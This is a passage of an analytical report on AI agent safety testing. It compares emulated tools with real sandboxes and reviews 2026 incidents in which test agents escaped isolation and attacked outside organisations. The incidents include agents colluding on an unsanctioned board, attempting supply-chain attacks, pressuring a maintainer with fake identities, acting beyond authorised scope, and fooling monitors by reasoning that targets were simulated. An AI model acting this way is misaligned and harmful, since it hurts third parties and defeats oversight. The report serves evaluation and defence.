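Suppose an employee once gave Codex the disk-space task, and the old agent listed the largest folders, asked about `exports_old` and stopped. The new agent also lists the folders, and the emulator can copy the recorded listing. The new agent then searches the code for the folder's name. This search runs in the container and finds the billing program if it is part of that code. If the program exists only in the server's list of scheduled jobs, the search misses it. Past replies show what such lists look like, but not what was on this one. Read-only access would reveal the job if the access extends to that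 server and the job is still there. Otherwise the emulator invents an answer, as it would have without any records.

If the agent deletes the folder `exports_old` on the remote server, the emulator writes a reply, but the folder isn't actually deleted. A later read-only request would still find it, so the emulator has to track the deletion and correct the result. The deployment records supply facts about the past, but they don't track these changes.

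Recorded outages matter for measuring safety because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. Emulators tend to report success by default, so copying the failures from the original run restores some of the situations in which that behavior may occur.

The system runs local commands in a container, which is a real sandbox, and uses the emulator for the agent's other tool calls. When the agent runs a program's tests in the container, the code determines whether they pass, so no language model has to predict the outcome. Good results from this system are therefore not evidence that an emulator would do as well without the container and the deployment records.

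### What the discriminator test proves

The researchers measured realism with a paired comparison much like the realism win rate. They gave GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two continuations, one recorded and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of pairs when the emulator had none of the additions and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each addition that the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

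The 49.5% was measured against one discriminator. Over eight rounds, AI agents rewrote the emulator's instructions and the discriminator's instructions in turn. This makes the test harder than tuning against a fixed discriminator, but the emulator was still tuned to remove the signs that this discriminator notices, and another might notice different ones. OpenAI's later simulations used GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, and the simulated runs won 42% and 42.6% of pairs, still far above 11.6%. The agents had also changed, so a sharper discriminator may not be the only reason these figures are lower than 49.5%.

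A more basic limit is that an emulated run can look real and still end differently from the real one. No discriminator would flag an empty reply to the search for scheduled jobs, even though that reply leads the agent to delete the billing data.

The average is also barely affected by the runs that matter most. OpenAI grades misaligned behavior from 0 to 4, where severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 runs contain about 12 such cases. If the emulator had been obviously unrealistic in all 12, the win rate would have fallen by only about 0.005 percentage points.

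Comparing failure rates directly gives better evidence. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own Codex conversations with the emulator, and counted each kind of misaligned behavior in the simulated and the original runs. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other. Unlike any of the benchmark comparisons, this one measures safety failures in the same agent on the same tasks and changes only the tools, replacing the systems that employees actually used with the hybrid emulator.

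Replaying a model's own conversations is also the easiest case for the emulator, because the model will often repeat its earlier calls and the emulator can then return the recorded replies. The records help less with a new model that works differently. Agreement within error bars also proves little about rare behavior, because the bars are wide when there are few cases. The result supports using the hybrid to estimate the common, mostly minor failures of a model that resembles the old one.

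### Which agent forecasts OpenAI checked

The GPT-5.4 comparison tested the simulator on a model already in use. In April, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. The June paper presents these predictions but does not compare them with real GPT-5.5 rates. Some of the conversations came from employees' use of a pre-final GPT-5.5, so the predictions were not based only on old records.

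OpenAI has since published two more agent simulations, one in the GPT-5.6 card in July and one in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

| New agent | Forecast, compared with the previous model | Simulated run taken for the real one | Comparison with real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Slightly more low-severity misbehavior | 47.5% in April, 49.5% in June | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More severity-3 actions | 42% | Similar rise in internal monitoring |
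| GPT-6 Astra | 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above | 42.6% | None reported |

Of the three forecasts, only the one for GPT-5.6 Sol has a reported check. OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's internal use. This is encouraging, since the simulation could have predicted no change or an improvement. But OpenAI did not report both the predicted and observed rates, or register a forecast beforehand. Part of the replayed material again came from a pre-final version of the model being tested, so internal use had begun before the simulation was complete.

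For the more detailed Astra forecast, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but a difference in Astra's favor is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra did worse in one category, searching for credentials.

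Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Some of its good behavior could therefore be a response to the test. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. Voiced suspicions therefore can't explain the whole difference, but suspicions that the model kept out of its reasoning still might. The problem is likely to grow, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of a later system card by the blogger thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

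Even the chat forecasts have become harder to check. The simulation of GPT-5.5 suggested that it would fabricate facts more often. OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations had caused false positives, and planned to investigate. The same blogger, thezvi, objected in *GPT 5.5* that a developer with no time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst until it does. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real rates. A forecast is more useful than an ordinary test score because someone can later check whether it was right, but only if the developer keeps a working copy of the old measurement.

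### What the records leave out

Only developers have the deployment records, so Williams and colleagues tested what outsiders could do by repeating the chat study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, and the simulation correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would behave better. An outside auditor could use that as a rough guide. A similar test for agents would need a public collection that includes the tool replies and the users' code as it stood at the time, and few companies would agree to publish that material. OpenAI's own agent simulations cover only its employees, and OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use rather than about its customers.

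Old records also lack requests for things the old product couldn't do. If a new version of the agent can manage cloud storage, the records will have no requests for that, and the collection of past replies will have no examples of what the storage tool returns. A simulation can therefore cover the agent's familiar work thoroughly and still miss every failure that comes with the new tool. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such jumps in capability.

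Rare failures take many runs to detect. OpenAI estimates that its chat experiments can detect failures down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The agent samples are smaller. Neither Astra nor Sol received a severity-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. Developers could replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the biased selection, but they would first have to identify those conversations.

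A grader in the automated audit can count a new kind of misbehavior only after someone has noticed it. Williams and colleagues show that their audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is their only example, and the behavior was fairly common.

Finally, the records help less the further a run departs from the original. If each tool call has a 2% chance of being one that the old agent never made and that the records can't answer, 87% of runs will contain at least one such call within the first hundred. A new model's safety is also most likely to differ from the old one's at these points. In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find the names where it looked, so it ran the cleanup on three other machines without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. If an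 emulator had listed the names the agent was searching for, the agent would have had no reason to choose other machines, and the run would have looked normal.

Testers could find out how much this matters by noting where each simulated run first departs from the deployment record and reporting failure rates separately for early and late departures. They could then rebuild a sample of the early-departing runs in a real sandbox, where real software would supply the replies missing from the record.

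## The cost and the dangers of real sandboxes

Rebuilding even a few dozen runs in a real sandbox takes far more work than emulating them. Unlike emulation, it also risks letting an agent reach real people, because the agent runs real software. In 2026, agents under test attacked companies and individuals who had no part in the tests.

### What a realistic machine costs

Li and colleagues estimate that an emulated case takes about 15 minutes and a real one about 8 hours, or 32 times as long. If those hours are the labor of preparing a case, they are only part of the expense. Someone also has to reset the machine between runs, pay for computing, repair what breaks and keep the agent inside the sandbox.

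For the disk-space task, a real server needs a working billing program and 40 gigabytes of believable records, while an emulator needs only a paragraph of instructions. Testers can easily reset a single server by restoring a saved copy of its disk. Resetting several connected services is harder, and testers can't reset anything the agent changed outside the sandbox.

Computing is the one cost that emulation may not reduce, because the emulator is itself a language model that runs at every tool call. Long runs are expensive with either method. In a September reassessment of its incidents, Anthropic (2026) reports that the runs involved each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a hundred runs of that length would take about 1,000 to 3,400 hours. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough. Shortening the runs themselves is riskier, because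 AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability.

Environments also break. *Anthropic's Improving our alignment and security efforts (2026)* describes a freeze of about a month, starting in April, on changes to the company's model training environments. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations. The share may differ for safety tests, but similar faults there have had worse results. In one test, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the agent was still working. In another, the agent accidentally cut off its own target, and its command to give up failed because of a fault in the harness. Both agents then searched elsewhere and broke into other people's systems.

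The cost of isolation is harder to estimate because it includes checking that nothing went wrong. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The sandbox must also keep out information about the evaluator, because an agent that knows it is on an evaluator's machine has good reason to suspect a test. In April, AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

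### What 400 hours buys

At the rates Li and colleagues give, a team with 400 hours could prepare 1,600 emulated cases or 50 real ones.

| | 1,600 emulated cases | 50 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error at a failure rate of 20% | 2 points | 11 points |
| Chance of including a situation found in 1 case in 100 | Almost certain | 40% |
| Error caused by emulation | Unknown, and the same however many cases there are | None |

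Which set gives the better estimate of the failure rate depends on the emulator's error. Let *p* be the failure rate with real tools, *b* the error that emulation adds, and *n*ₑ and *n*ᵣ the numbers of emulated and real cases. Comparing the average squared errors shows that the emulated estimate is closer, on average, when approximately

b² < p(1 − p) × (1/nᵣ − 1/nₑ).

With *p* at 20%, the 1,600 emulated cases give the better estimate if *b*, the amount by which emulation shifts the failure rate, is less than 5.6 percentage points. With ten times the budget, this threshold falls to 1.8 points, so a real sandbox makes more sense for a team that can afford many cases. However, nobody knows *b* without running some cases with real tools.

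Reusing a server for several cases reduces the time needed per case, but those cases provide less information than the same number on separate servers. If a server takes 6 hours to build and each case on it takes another 2, the team can build 15 servers with ten cases each, or 150 cases, in 390 hours. But an agent that overlooks the scheduled jobs in one case will often overlook them in the next case on that server. If outcomes on the same server have a correlation of 0.2, the 150 cases are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, according to the formula that Kohli used for effective votes.

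The team could also split its hours between 800 emulated cases and 25 real ones. If it takes 25 cases that the emulated test rated safe, reruns them in a real sandbox and finds no failures, up to 11% of all such cases could still be failures, at 95% confidence. Twenty-five reruns are therefore enough to expose a very poor emulator but not a moderately bad one.

### Tests that reached outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the case that led the company to check its own tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluation organization, reviewed the incident in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly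 isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed on July 30 that, in six of them, its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The agents could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, although the prompts described a simulation without internet access. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the agent attacked that company. In another test, an agent published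 malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the software registry removed it.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. The delay was in fact longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

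AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. *AISI's Incident Report (2026)* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within about an hour, but the agents' activity had begun on July 25.

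According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits. It did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

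Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are less reliable than the sample sizes suggest because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. In a sealed sandbox, a reset would have removed all of this before the next run.

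To measure what the models could do, the testers in all the Anthropic and AISI runs had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often the released products would cause such harm.

### Did the agents think the targets were real?

If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise, the attack may show that the agent misunderstood its situation rather than that it was willing to harm people. Anthropic leaned towards this explanation in July because the agents' reasoning often described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

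The agents made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Mythos 5 briefly reasoned that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet was real, then decided it was simulated and never properly revisited the question.

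Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence to suit its task. When researchers showed each tool reply separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the replies to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a probable sign of a real system in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers replayed parts of the runs with added information to test whether the agent's beliefs affected its behavior. The table shows how often the agent still acted against the outside target.

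| Agent | Added information | Acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
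| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

When there were signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but continued just as often. Its belief in a simulation therefore can't fully excuse its actions. The plain statement that the target was real stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead. So the incident shows that it was willing to take harmful actions when the evidence was mixed, but not that it would attack a target it was certain was real. For Opus 4.7, having permission mattered much more than whether the target was real.

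These experiments share a limitation with emulated tests. When a replay lasted more than one turn, a Claude model wrote the tool replies, so part of the explanation for a failure on the real internet rests on emulated tools. The replays also began in the middle of a run, so some of the harmful behavior may have been a continuation of the agent's earlier actions.

A single run is weak evidence of a model's propensity. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped by itself after recognizing a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Dividing the six runs in the July disclosure by the 141,006 reviewed would also be misleading. The result, about one in 23,500, depends on how many of the reviewed runs had an open route to the internet and a task that gave the agent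 a reason to use it.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation with emulated tools, using an internal version of Petri. Agents received a capture-the-flag task that they could solve only by exceeding its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In all the harmful runs, the agent reasoned as if the situation were fake in some way, this time correctly, so the test can't be used to distinguish an agent that is reckless with real systems from one that correctly spots a simulation. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior.

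Agents may readily assume they are in a simulation partly because of how they were trained. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that the website or program it was using was not real. A model with that habit is dangerous in ordinary use too, since it can't always tell which systems are real.

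### AISI's simulated test in September

A full simulation lets testers study attacks on outsiders without endangering them. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, again with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the maintainers of the targeted software were also simulated.

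Astra's rate of 29.2%, against 21% for Mythos 5 in July, does not show that Astra is more dangerous. The July figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts, while the September figure counts only completed attacks. An attack's success can depend on who is being deceived. In July, a human maintainer refused the code, and a simulated one might be easier or harder to persuade. The July runs also included misconfigured prompts and agents that found what other agents had left behind. Finally, the September test was simulated, so an agent that decided nothing was real would have been correct.

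Both tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, but one run in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 6.3% found in simulation.

Two other tests show how much this model's rate depends on what testers count. *Axios' AI's alarming new skill (2026)* reports that AISI found every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible.

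| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Any attempt at an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| AISI's July runs | An unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% (1 of 35 runs) |
| AISI's September simulation | A completed supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the permitted scope | 48% |

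Astra exceeded its scope in 0% of cases in OpenAI's test, so it looks far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol there, but it looks far worse in AISI's simulation. Both results could be accurate, since a model may stay within limits on one kind of task and exceed them on another. Astra's perfect score is therefore no evidence that it would leave external software projects alone.

### How evaluators changed their practice

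Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began reviewing transcripts. By August 31 it had resumed them under new rules. It also asked outside evaluators to follow these rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Tests now run without internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before each test. The model first tries to escape the sandbox under close human supervision. Evaluators also confirm that each challenge has a solution, state in the prompt what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen.

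The replays support some of these rules. When researchers told the internal research model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. A solvable task or a permitted way to stop removes much of the pressure to look elsewhere. The evidence for stating the scope is more mixed. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In a run of more than a thousand actions, instructions given at the start may have lost their effect long before the agent has a reason to break them.

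Anthropic also advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas a false claim that there is no internet gives the agent a reason to think that any website it reaches is simulated.

Live monitoring protects outsiders but limits what a test can measure. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The tester learns that the agent attempted the action, but not whether it would have worked or what the agent would have done next. An agent's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.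 With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that the new live monitors caught such behavior reliably.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in a test, which it used to grant by default on its cyber ranges. In August it announced finer network controls for the ranges, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. On October 1 it published an update on these changes and the remaining work, and on October 12 it published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need. On October 23 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the supply-chain attack. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

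Each of these precautions adds to the time that real sandboxes require. If validation and monitoring add two hours to each real case, the team with 400 hours can prepare 40 cases instead of 50.
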